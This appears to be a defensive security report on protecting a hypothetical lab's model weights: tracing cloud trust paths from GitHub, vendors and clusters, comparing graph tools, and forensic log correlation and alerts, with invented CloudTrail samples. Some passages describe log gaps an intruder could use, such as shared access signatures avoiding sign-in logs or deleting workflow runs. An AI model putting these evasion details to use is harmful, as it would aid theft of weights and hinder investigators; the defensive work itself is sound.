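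For a vendor, the missing data exists but belongs to another company. Hu and Khurshid built a second tool for auditors whose clients won't hand over all their settings. The client answers yes-or-no questions about individual permissions, and the tool uses each answer to choose the next question. With a limit of 100 questions, it missed 27 percent of the escalations in the main test, and it needed an average of 19 questions for each one it found. Example Lab could ask Example Audit a few similar questions, starting with which programs and employees can use the role that scans customers' accounts.

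### Wildcards and repositories that do not exist yet

A joined graph that compares `repo:example-lab/*` with GitHub's current list would draw 400 edges. Whether a new repository adds another depends on the exact pattern, because GitHub now puts permanent numbers in new repositories' subjects:

| Pattern | Matches today | Would match a repository created tomorrow |
|---|---|---|
| `repo:example-lab/*` | The 400 older repositories | None |
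| `repo:example-lab@123456/*` | Repositories that use numbered subjects | Any in the organization |
| `repo:example-lab*` | All of the above, plus strangers' organizations with similar names | Any in the organization, or in a stranger's organization with a similar name |

The first pattern used to match future repositories too, and it still does on GitHub Enterprise Server, which lacks the numbered format. On GitHub's hosted service, the set of repositories it matches can now only shrink, so a tool that treats the pattern as covering every repository Example Lab will ever have would be out of date.

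An engineer might add the second pattern so that new repositories can deploy. Each new repository then becomes another entry point, without any change to the trust policy. The graph therefore needs an edge to the role from everyone who can create a repository in the organization. Likewise, the pattern `repo:example-lab/inference-server:*` accepts branches that don't exist yet, so the edge should start from the people who can create them.

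Vendor accounts raise the same problem. SpecterOps' *Attack Path Management Comes to AWS* (2026) points out that a policy that trusts a whole account also trusts identities created in that account after the policy was written.

If a trust policy names a deleted repository, a graph of current repositories has no node to start the edge from, so the role can wrongly appear unreachable. GitHub's numbered subjects now block most strangers who take over a deleted repository's name, but a tool should still give the name its own node and flag it for review.

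### AWS IAM Access Analyzer

In AWS's own tool, IAM Access Analyzer, an administrator chooses either one account or the whole organization as the zone of trust. According to AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer findings*, the tool then reports each policy that gives someone outside the zone access to something inside it. The tool does not need a list of outside identities, and it treats all sharing within the zone as safe.

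AWS's *Understand how IAM Access Analyzer findings work* explains that a system called Zelkova translates a policy into logical statements. Solvers, which are programs that determine whether any set of values can make such statements true, then work out what access the policy allows. Zelkova starts with broad questions and makes them more specific. This reasoning covers every request the policy could allow, including requests from identities that don't exist yet.

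Access Analyzer also ignores the current state of outside accounts. This protects other customers' privacy, and it means a vendor account with no suitable role today still appears in the findings. The tool evaluates only certain conditions, mainly those on values that outsiders cannot directly influence. When it cannot determine whether a statement grants outside access, it reports the statement anyway, even though this causes some false alarms.

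AWS's *ExternalAccessDetails* lists the contents of a finding, including the outside principal, the permitted actions and the relevant condition. An analyzer that covers only the weights account should report that the infrastructure role trusts another account, the audit role trusts the vendor and the weight-reader role trusts the cluster's issuer. A second analyzer, in the deploy role's account, should report that the deploy role trusts GitHub. Example Lab would then have four findings for 402 entry points, and the findings would not show that one of them covers 400 of those entry points.

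The choice of zone also affects the findings. If Example Lab chose the whole organization, the finding about the infrastructure role would disappear, and no finding would show the path from the test account through artifact-sync.

A separate, paid analysis lists the identities inside the zone that can access chosen resources, such as the weight bucket. It does not work for organizations with more than 70,000 users and roles. AWS says the two analyses together cover "all possible access to a particular resource". This seems true of access that current policies grant directly. But AWS does not describe the analysis as following role chains or finding identities that could rewrite the policies, so Example Lab should use the list as the starting point for a path search.

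Access Analyzer does not report access by AWS's own services, so it would miss a bucket of model weights that lets such a service read files on any customer's behalf. It can take 30 minutes to detect a changed policy and up to 24 hours to detect a changed resource control policy, which is longer than a thief might need to copy a model.

### Principal Mapper and Cartography

Principal Mapper (PMapper) is an older open-source tool from the security company NCC Group. It builds a graph whose nodes are users and roles and whose edges show which ones can obtain another's credentials. NCC Group's *Tool Release Principal Mapper v1.1.0 Update* describes how that version added service control policies and access between an organization's accounts.

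*CloudLens* (2024) criticizes PMapper for leaving out data stores, which prevents it from detecting data theft. The criticism is fair for PMapper's built-in checks, which look for ways to gain more permissions, but an analyst can also use its query commands, which follow role chains, to find out who can read a particular bucket. PMapper's handling of outside accounts is a bigger gap for Example Lab. A modified version of the tool, *Principal Mapper*, creates nodes for these accounts and separates their access from access between the organization's own accounts.

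Cartography is an open-source project that gathers data from more than 30 platforms into one database. Its *AWS Schema* includes a "foreign" label for an account that a role trusts but that Cartography has not collected. A vendor's account therefore appears as a node with no internal detail, which is enough to show which outside companies the developer's roles trust. However, SpecterOps notes that Cartography records relationships without evaluating whether the permissions authorize an action.

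Prowler's *Cross-Account Role Trust for Privilege Escalation (STS-002)* finds roles that trust an entire outside account, but its graph does not record whether the trust policy has a condition requiring an external ID. The query therefore returns protected and unprotected roles together, and a person has to sort them. It would not return the narrower vendor role proposed for Example Lab, because that role trusts only one role in Example Audit's account. For a role that seems to trust everyone, Prowler uses a single node named "*" and again recommends a manual check.

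Datadog's *IAM role with privilege-escalation capability can be assumed by a third party* also treats the vendor's account as the start of a path, but alerts only if the role could gain administrator access. This would reduce the number of alerts, but it could miss a vendor role that can only read weights.

Cartography has recently added data from GitHub. NewReleases' *github cartography-cncf/cartography 0.127.0* lists support for GitHub Actions. Cartography now also reads workflow files for the outside actions, secrets and permissions they use, according to NewReleases' *github cartography-cncf/cartography 0.129.0*. With both systems in one database, an engineer could match repositories to roles, but the match is reliable only if it accounts for the conditions in each trust policy.

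### BloodHound's joined graph

BloodHound goes furthest in joining the two sides. Its OpenGraph feature lets developers add new kinds of node and edge, so one graph can hold data from both GitHub and AWS. SpecterOps supports a GitHub collector called OpenHound and lists GitHound as an alternative. It says its research on GitHub attack paths is still in progress.

SpecterOps' *GH_CanAssumeIdentity* documents the edge that connects GitHub to cloud identities. The edge can start at a repository, a branch or an environment, and it leads to an AWS role or an Azure federated credential. If an AWS role trusts only the production environment of the inference-server repository, the graph can therefore show one edge to that role, from that environment, and none from other repositories.

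The graph also extends back from there to people. SpecterOps lists an edge that shows who can push to a branch, and BloodHound calculates this edge from the branch's protection rules, push restrictions and exemptions. Another edge shows which repositories and branches can send jobs to a self-hosted runner. To show the path through Example Lab's GPU runner, the graph would also have to connect GitHub's record of the runner to the AWS machine and its role.

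Tracing an attack path further back can show that it starts before the repository. In a brochure for the GitHub product, SpecterOps (2026) describes a client where any employee with an account provisioned through Okta, the staff login service, could take over critical repositories. Counting that client's repositories would have understated how many people had an attack path.

The joined graph still contains guesses. SpecterOps' *GH_Environment* describes a job's ability to request a token for an environment as an upper bound, because GitHub can reduce a job's permissions at run time, for example if a pull request from a fork started the job. Required reviewers make an intruder's work harder but don't remove the path, so the best graph keeps the edge and displays the review rule beside it.

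A naming difference in the documentation could also break the connection. The GitHub edge leads to a node kind called "AWSRole", whereas AWSHound calls its roles "AWS_Role". This may be only a slip, but a team that uses both collectors should confirm that the path from one known repository continues into AWS.

On the serving side, AWSHound uses a cluster's issuer address and a role's trust policy to work out which clusters in Amazon's Kubernetes service can use the role. It never contacts the cluster, so it can't show who can start a pod there. Example Lab's serving cluster is in Google Cloud, where AWSHound collects nothing, so the tool would not show the 40 people who administer that cluster.

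### How accurate the tools are

The most useful comparison for external trust is haitmg.pl's *5 AWS IAM Privesc Scanners vs 57 Paths* (2026), which ran five open-source tools on an account with 57 deliberately planted paths. Its author also wrote cloud-audit, one of the tools, and 25 of the paths came from that tool's catalog. The other 32 give a fairer ranking. Only two of the 57 paths began outside the organization, and the last two columns show the results for those:

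| Tool | All 57 paths | The 32 independent paths | Role that trusts any AWS account | Role that trusts one outside account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cloud-audit | 53 | 28 | Found | Found |
| Prowler | 37 | 31 | Found | Found |
| Cloudsplaining | 20 | 20 | Missed | Missed |
| PMapper | 19 | 14 | Found | Missed |
| CloudFox | 4 | 1 | Found | Found |

CloudFox had by far the lowest overall score but found both outside paths, because it lists role trusts for a person to read. PMapper missed the outside account but was one of only two tools to find a chain of three role assumptions, which Prowler and cloud-audit both missed. A high overall score therefore doesn't reliably indicate how well a tool handles vendors or role chains. PMapper's last release was in January 2022, and it needs an old version of Python.

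Hu and Khurshid tested PMapper and two other tools on configurations that each contained a known escalation. PMapper did best of the three, but it missed 12 percent of 500 synthetic cases, 29 percent of 31 public ones and both real ones, which came from a cloud security startup. Their own tool missed none. It may have had an advantage on the synthetic cases, because a language model wrote them using some of the AWS documentation that the tool's templates came from. Every configuration contained an escalation, so the test provides little evidence about false alarms.

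These results fit an older pattern. In 2021, according to Datadog Security Labs, four open-source tools each found between 14 and 22 of 31 known paths. Bishop Fox's *IAM Vulnerable* concluded at the time that no tool could both find every known path and remove every false alarm.

None of the 57 paths in the April test involved GitHub or any other outside issuer, so the test provides no evidence about edges from build jobs. SpecterOps claims that BloodHound's commercial version keeps false positives "to near zero" for AWS escalations but gives no measurements. Its developers ask AWSHound users to report paths they do not believe.

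A developer such as Example Lab could test its own tools by creating a few roles with no permissions in an empty account, each with one known fault: a wildcard that covers the whole organization, a repository name that nobody uses anymore, or trust in a vendor's whole account. It could then check which faults the tools find.

### Example Lab's 402 entry points

The count covers access from outside Example Lab's AWS accounts through its four original roles. Searching backwards from weight storage gives three branches:

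```text
weights  <-  infrastructure role  <-  deploy role  <-  400 repositories
weights  <-  audit role           <-  Example Audit
weights  <-  weight-reader role   <-  serving cluster
```

Narrowing two roles removes nearly all the entry points:

| Change | Repositories | Vendor | Serving cluster | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 1 | 1 | 402 |
| The deploy role accepts only inference-server's production environment | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
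| The audit role can no longer read or decrypt stored objects | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

All 400 repositories reach the deploy role through the same edge, so correcting one condition cuts off access for 399 of them. Finding and deleting abandoned repositories one by one would have taken far longer and achieved less.

Adding GitHub's issuer as a node raises the totals to 403, 4 and 3. The issuer keeps its edge to the deploy role in all three cases, because narrowing the condition only changes which claims a forged token must contain. A forged token would also bypass the environment's reviewers, because GitHub would have no job to hold for approval.

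A compromised issuer would therefore reopen the route through the deploy and infrastructure roles. It would not reopen the vendor's route, because Example Audit uses AWS credentials and its role can no longer read the weights. The serving cluster would also be unaffected because it has its own issuer. The cluster's issuer could be another node, but anyone who controlled that issuer would probably already control the cluster.

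Removing the deploy role's access to the infrastructure role would cut this path for both inference-server and the issuer. But the separate storage pipeline would then need access, and if its jobs also ran on GitHub, the totals would still be 2 without the issuer and 3 with it. Security would still improve because only a few people can change the remaining repository, but the count would not reflect that. Running the storage pipeline inside AWS would remove GitHub's issuer from the graph, but the system that replaced it would become the new entry point.

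### Whether edges should carry likelihoods

A plain graph gives an abandoned demo and GitHub's token service the same weight. A tool could estimate the probability that an intruder crosses each edge and multiply the probabilities along each path, but the result depends heavily on how success on one edge is related to success on the others.

Suppose each of the 400 repositories has a 0.1 percent chance of compromise in a given year. If the compromises are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.999^400, or about 33 percent. If the repositories can only be compromised together, for instance through a sabotaged library that they all use, the chance is 0.1 percent. Example Lab's repositories share some engineers, libraries and runners, so the true figure is between the two, but a graph of permissions does not show where in that range it falls.

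An intruder who wants the weights will look for the easiest path, and if Example Lab closes it, they will try the next one. An average of past attacks on other companies would not capture this.

Published data is of little help in choosing the numbers. The figures for unclaimed repository names and overprivileged vendor roles show how common these faults are, but not how often intruders use them. The haitmg.pl comparison suggests weighting paths by how often they appear in real incidents, but notes that this data is harder to get. The UNC6426 intrusion shows that an edge from GitHub to AWS can lead to administrator access, but one case isn't enough to estimate how often that happens.

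Some apparent uncertainties are facts that someone can look up. For example, Datadog Security Labs lists prerequisites for each path in its catalog, such as that a Lambda function has a role and that something runs it.

Other conditions depend on what the intruder has already reached. In AWSHound's demonstration, one role requires an external ID, but an earlier role on the same path can read that ID from the account's stored parameters. AWSHound keeps the condition on the edge, where an analyst can compare it with what the intruder has gained so far. A fixed probability for external IDs would make this path look safer than it is.

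The developer's own records are the best available evidence. Access Analyzer can report roles that nobody has used for a chosen period. If a role that trusts an outsider has been idle for a year, the developer can usually delete it without estimating anything. GitHub's settings show how many people can change a branch and whether a deployment needs a second person's approval.

With facts like these, Example Lab could label each starting point with what an intruder would need:

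| Starting point | What an intruder needs |
|---|---|
| Documentation website, before the deploy role was narrowed | One engineer's account |
| inference-server's production environment | An engineer's account and a reviewer's, or malicious code in an approved release |
| Serving cluster | The account of any of its 40 administrators, or control of the model server |
| GitHub's issuer | Control of GitHub's token-signing service |

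A tool that only counted these requirements would make a mistake that a person would not: it would rank the issuer as an easier target than the production environment because the issuer has one requirement and the production environment has two. The labels also stay accurate if someone updates them when the settings change, whereas a percentage would need a new estimate. On this evidence, Example Lab should work on the serving cluster next, since any one of 40 people's accounts could open a path to the weights.

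## Tracing a cloud session back to the build job that started it

After a theft, an investigator has to find out which of the possible routes in the permission graph the intruder took. Suppose Example Lab has not yet narrowed its roles, and its security team discovers that the infrastructure role has read weight files, which it has no reason to do. The team wants to know which build job used the role, which commit the job ran and who started it. This information is split between AWS and GitHub.

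### Following temporary keys through AWS

CloudTrail, AWS's activity log, writes a record for each request. The invented records below follow the layout of samples published by AWS, with most fields left out. In the first, a job exchanges its identity token for the deploy role's credentials:

```json
{
  "eventTime": "2026-12-01T09:14:05Z",
  "eventName": "AssumeRoleWithWebIdentity",
  "recipientAccountId": "111122223333",
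  "userIdentity": {
    "type": "WebIdentityUser",
    "userName": "repo:example-lab/docs-website:ref:refs/heads/main"
  },
  "requestParameters": {
    "roleArn": "arn:aws:iam::111122223333:role/deploy",
    "roleSessionName": "GitHubActions"
  },
  "responseElements": {
    "credentials": { "accessKeyId": "ASIADEPLOYKEYEXAMPLE" }
  }
}
```

The user name is the token's subject. The access key ID is the part of the temporary credentials that is not secret, and AWS leaves the secret key out of the log. The job then uses these credentials to request the infrastructure role:

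```json
{
  "eventTime": "2026-12-01T09:14:09Z",
  "eventName": "AssumeRole",
  "recipientAccountId": "111122223333",
  "sharedEventID": "example-shared-id",
  "userIdentity": {
    "type": "AssumedRole",
    "accessKeyId": "ASIADEPLOYKEYEXAMPLE"
  },
  "requestParameters": {
    "roleArn": "arn:aws:iam::444455556666:role/infrastructure",
    "roleSessionName": "release"
  },
  "responseElements": {
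    "credentials": { "accessKeyId": "ASIAINFRAKEY1EXAMPLE" }
  }
}
```

After changing the bucket and key policies, the job reads the weights:

```json
{
  "eventTime": "2026-12-01T09:15:32Z",
  "eventName": "GetObject",
  "recipientAccountId": "444455556666",
  "userIdentity": {
    "type": "AssumedRole",
    "arn": "arn:aws:sts::444455556666:assumed-role/infrastructure/release",
    "accessKeyId": "ASIAINFRAKEY1EXAMPLE"
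  },
  "requestParameters": {
    "bucketName": "example-lab-weights",
    "key": "model-a/part-0001"
  }
}
```

The investigator works backwards from the read record. Its key ID matches the one AWS issued in the second record, and the key ID used to make that second request matches the one issued in the first record, which contains the name of the documentation website's repository. Searching for the infrastructure session's key ID also turns up the policy changes.

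The trail can have several gaps. For example, CloudTrail records object reads only if the developer has turned on that logging for the bucket. Without those records, the team would see the policy changes but might not know whether anyone had copied the files.

The weights account's log is also not enough by itself, because its copy of the `AssumeRole` record identifies the caller mainly by account number. The investigator needs the shared event ID to find the fuller copy in the deploy role's account. If separate teams run the two accounts, they should agree in advance who can search both logs.

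AWS's *CloudTrail userIdentity element* says that the key ID may be missing or blank for security reasons. In that case, the investigator can instead match the role, the session name and the time AWS issued the credentials, which later records repeat. This evidence is weaker because two jobs that start at the same time may use the same session name.

Key IDs don't help if the intruder reached a role without assuming it directly. For example, an intruder who replaces a Lambda function's code gets the function's role, but AWS issues that role's credentials to the function. The investigator has to search for whoever last changed the code.

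### Session names, source identity and session tags

AWS has three labels that could make this search easier. One is the session name, which the caller picks when it assumes a role and can change when it assumes the next role in the chain. A workflow could use its run number as the session name, which would help trace an honest mistake, but an intruder could enter the number of someone else's run.

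Source identity is much better suited to investigations. According to AWS's *Monitor and control actions taken with assumed roles*, once the value is set, nobody can change it during the session. It carries over when the session takes on another role and appears in the records of later requests. The security company Red Canary tested this by setting a source identity of "followMe" and tracking it through two role assumptions to a final request.

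Session tags are labels that policies can check. They carry over to the next role only if the caller or the token marks them as transitive, and AWS logs them when a session assumes a role.

| Identifier | Who sets it | Carries over to the next role | Can a GitHub token set it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | GitHub | No | Yes |
| Session name | The caller | No | No |
| Source identity | The token's issuer, or the caller if it is still unset | Yes | No |
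| Session tags | The token's issuer or the caller | Only if transitive | No |

The last column is a problem for build jobs because a federated token can set a source identity or session tags only through special claims that AWS recognizes, and GitHub's tokens don't contain them. Custom properties can't supply those claims either, because GitHub prefixes the property names with "repo_property_".

A GitHub job can still set a source identity when it moves from the deploy role to the infrastructure role, if both roles' policies allow it. But the job chooses the value, so it is no more trustworthy than a session name. AWS also doesn't record the source identity when one of its own services acts for the caller, so it could be missing from the records of changes made through CloudFormation.

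### Google Cloud's logs

Google Cloud makes the first part of the search easier. Google Cloud's *Example logs for Workload Identity Federation* describes three records for a job that acts through a service account:

1. The token exchange, with the outside subject and the Google identity it became.
2. The request for the service account's credentials.
3. The later action, with the service account and the outside identity behind it.

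An investigator may therefore find the GitHub repository in the record of the action itself, without matching any keys. In an example from Mitiga, a cloud security company, the record includes the repository and shows that a pull request triggered the job.

An administrator has to turn on Data Access logs to capture the first two records and any object reads. The first two records matter because, Google Cloud warns, some services omit the external identity from the third.

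Both clouds keep incomplete logs of failed attempts. Google Cloud does not log token exchanges that fail because of invalid credentials, so a stranger testing a provider may leave no trace. AWS logs many failed exchanges, but when it refuses a request to assume a role in another account, it records the refusal only in the caller's account. Example Lab's weights account would therefore have no CloudTrail record of a test account's failed attempts to assume its roles.

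### Entra and Azure Storage

Microsoft gives each federated credential an ID and records it when an app uses the credential to sign in. The investigator looks up that ID in the app's settings to find the subject the credential accepts. This identifies the branch if the credential names only one, but a flexible credential may cover many. If someone has since deleted the credential, the investigator can't find the subject this way unless the company kept a copy of the app's settings.

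Connecting a sign-in to a file read is harder. Every Entra access token has a unique identifier, which Microsoft includes in the sign-in logs and in the logs of services such as Exchange and Teams. Microsoft does not list Azure Storage among them. According to Microsoft's published field list, storage logs instead contain a hash of the token, which cannot be turned back into the token. The hash shows which reads used the same token, but the investigator has to match those reads to a sign-in by identity and time. Storage logs also record the size of each response, so the investigator can estimate how much of a model was copied out of storage.

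*Cloud forensics* (Azed, Dreymann and P, 2025) points out that these storage logs are off by default. It also describes how someone with the right permissions can get around the sign-in log by creating a shared access signature, a signed link that lets anyone who has it read files without signing in. The link's use appears only in the storage logs. If an intruder's build job created such a link and another machine used it, the sign-in log would have no record of the download.

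### What check_run_id adds

Even a complete cloud log usually identifies only a repository and a branch or environment. Several jobs may have run there at about the same time, so the investigator still needs to find out which one requested the token.

In November 2025, GitHub added a `check_run_id` claim to its tokens to identify the exact job. The tokens already contained a run number and an attempt number, which counts retries. But one run can include separate jobs for testing, building and deploying, and they all share those two numbers.

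The claim helps only if the system that receives the token records it. None of the three large clouds seems to do so by default:

| Cloud | What its documented records keep | `check_run_id` |
|---|---|---|
| AWS | The subject and audience | No field for it |
| Google Cloud | The subject and the mapped Google identity | Only if an administrator adds it to the mapping |
| Entra | The ID of the credential that accepted the token | No field for it |

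AWS policies can't check the `check_run_id` claim either. trackr.live's *The Missing sub Condition*, a practitioner's blog post, lists the nine GitHub claims that AWS added in February, and `check_run_id` is not among them. AWS's sample record for SAML, an older login standard, includes the ID of the individual login statement, but its OIDC sample has no equivalent.

GitHub's example is a company's internal service running on Azure. Such a service receives the token directly and can log any claim in it.

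On Google Cloud, an administrator could add the job's number to the mapped subject:

```text
google.subject = assertion.sub + ':job:' + assertion.check_run_id
attribute.deployer = assertion.sub
```

The number would then appear in the logs. Each job would have a different subject, so the administrator would have to grant access through the second line, which stays the same across jobs. Existing grants to the old subject would stop working, so it would be safer to try this in a new pool.

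On AWS, Example Lab could run a small service between GitHub and the roles that lead to weights. The service would check each token, then request the role with a source identity such as "job-48291034567". That number would appear even in the log entry for reading a weight file, and the job could not change it. The service couldn't use the token's full subject because AWS doesn't allow colons or slashes in a source identity. The roles would have to stop trusting GitHub directly, or an intruder could skip the service.

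This would add another valuable target, since anyone who took over the service could obtain every role it can request. It seems worthwhile for two or three roles, but probably not for all of a company's deployments.

With the job's number, the investigator can look up the run, its commit and the account that started it. That account may belong to someone who did nothing wrong, like the TanStack maintainer whose merge triggered the poisoned release job, so the investigator also has to examine the libraries, cached files and third-party actions that the job used.

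### Missing and deleted records

If Example Audit's role reads something unexpected, Example Lab's log contains the vendor's account number and a session name chosen by the vendor's software. AWS's newer arrangement, temporary delegated access, marks a vendor's requests with a separate field, but that field contains only an account number. The vendor's records have to show which employee or program was responsible, so the contract should say how long the vendor keeps them and how quickly it must hand them over.

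The serving cluster raises the same problem, because AWS records that the service account "model-server" requested the weight-reader role, while the cluster's logs show who started the pod. When a program on AWS accesses Google Cloud, Google's record includes the AWS account, role and session name, according to Mitiga, and the investigator can look these up in CloudTrail.

Old records may be gone by the time anyone looks. AWS says CloudTrail's built-in history covers 90 days. To keep records longer, a company has to set up a trail, which saves them to a bucket. Entra keeps sign-in logs for 30 days, according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Entra ID Introduces Linkable Token Identifiers for Audit Events* (2025). The intruder in the Salesloft case had access to the company's GitHub account from March and stole customers' data in August, so neither default would have covered the whole attack.

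An intruder with write access to a GitHub repository can also delete its finished workflow runs, including their logs. CloudTrail would still have the subject, but the investigator could no longer look up the job. If the intruder had also deleted the branch, even the commit might be hard to find.

Example Lab should therefore copy each job's number, commit, starting account, and start and finish times to a separate account as soon as the job runs. These records take up little space. The lab should keep its CloudTrail records there too, out of reach of the deployment roles.

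### Alerts and the legitimate job

The same records can raise alarms while an attack is under way:

| Alert | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| A GitHub subject from another organization | A stranger using a faulty trust policy | An intruder in the company's own repositories |
| A repository that has not used this role before | The documentation website using the deploy role | An intruder in a repository that normally uses it |
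| A session still active after its job has finished | Stolen credentials in use on another machine | A theft that ends before the job does |
| Any role except weight-reader reading weights | The infrastructure role reading them | An intruder in the model server |

The first alert is the simplest, and Datadog Security Labs published a query for it in 2023. trackr.live expects it to raise almost no false alarms, even in a busy repository that starts thousands of sessions a day. The site recommends checking the user name field, because companies often drop the response fields from their logs to save money, and an alert that relies on a dropped field stops working without warning.

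Datadog's query recognizes only subjects that begin with the organization's name and a slash, so it would also flag every job that uses GitHub's new numbered format. trackr.live's *A Wildcard in Your OIDC Trust Policy Trusts Every Repo* offers a pattern that matches both the old and new formats. Shortening the recognized prefix to `repo:example-lab` would stop the false alarms, but the alert would then miss jobs from other organizations whose names start with `example-lab`.

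An alert that almost never fires may be broken for months before anyone notices. Example Lab could test this one by creating a role that has no permissions and trusts a second GitHub organization the lab owns, then having a job in that organization assume the role once a month.

On Azure, an intruder with enough access can add a federated credential that trusts an issuer they control. trackr.live's *A Federated Identity Credential Adds No Secret* notes that an alert for new passwords or keys will miss this change. Elastic's *Entra ID Service Principal Federated Credential Authentication by Unusual Client* looks for an app's first federated sign-in. New pipelines and migrations will also trigger that alert, so someone has to check each one with the app's owner. The alert may miss a credential added to an app that already uses federation.

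All these alerts arrive after the cloud has issued credentials, and someone still has to read them. UNC6426's victim took three days to notice the intrusion. For roles that can read weights or change access to them, Example Lab could have an alert cut off the session automatically. A false alarm might then interrupt a release, or take a model offline if it affected the weight-reader role.

The hardest case is an intruder inside a job that is supposed to read weights. Suppose a nightly test downloads a checkpoint to a runner, and a sabotaged library in that test sends the file elsewhere. The cloud's identity and storage logs would record the same repository, role and amount of data read as on any other night, so the best chance of noticing the theft would be to monitor the runner's outgoing network traffic.
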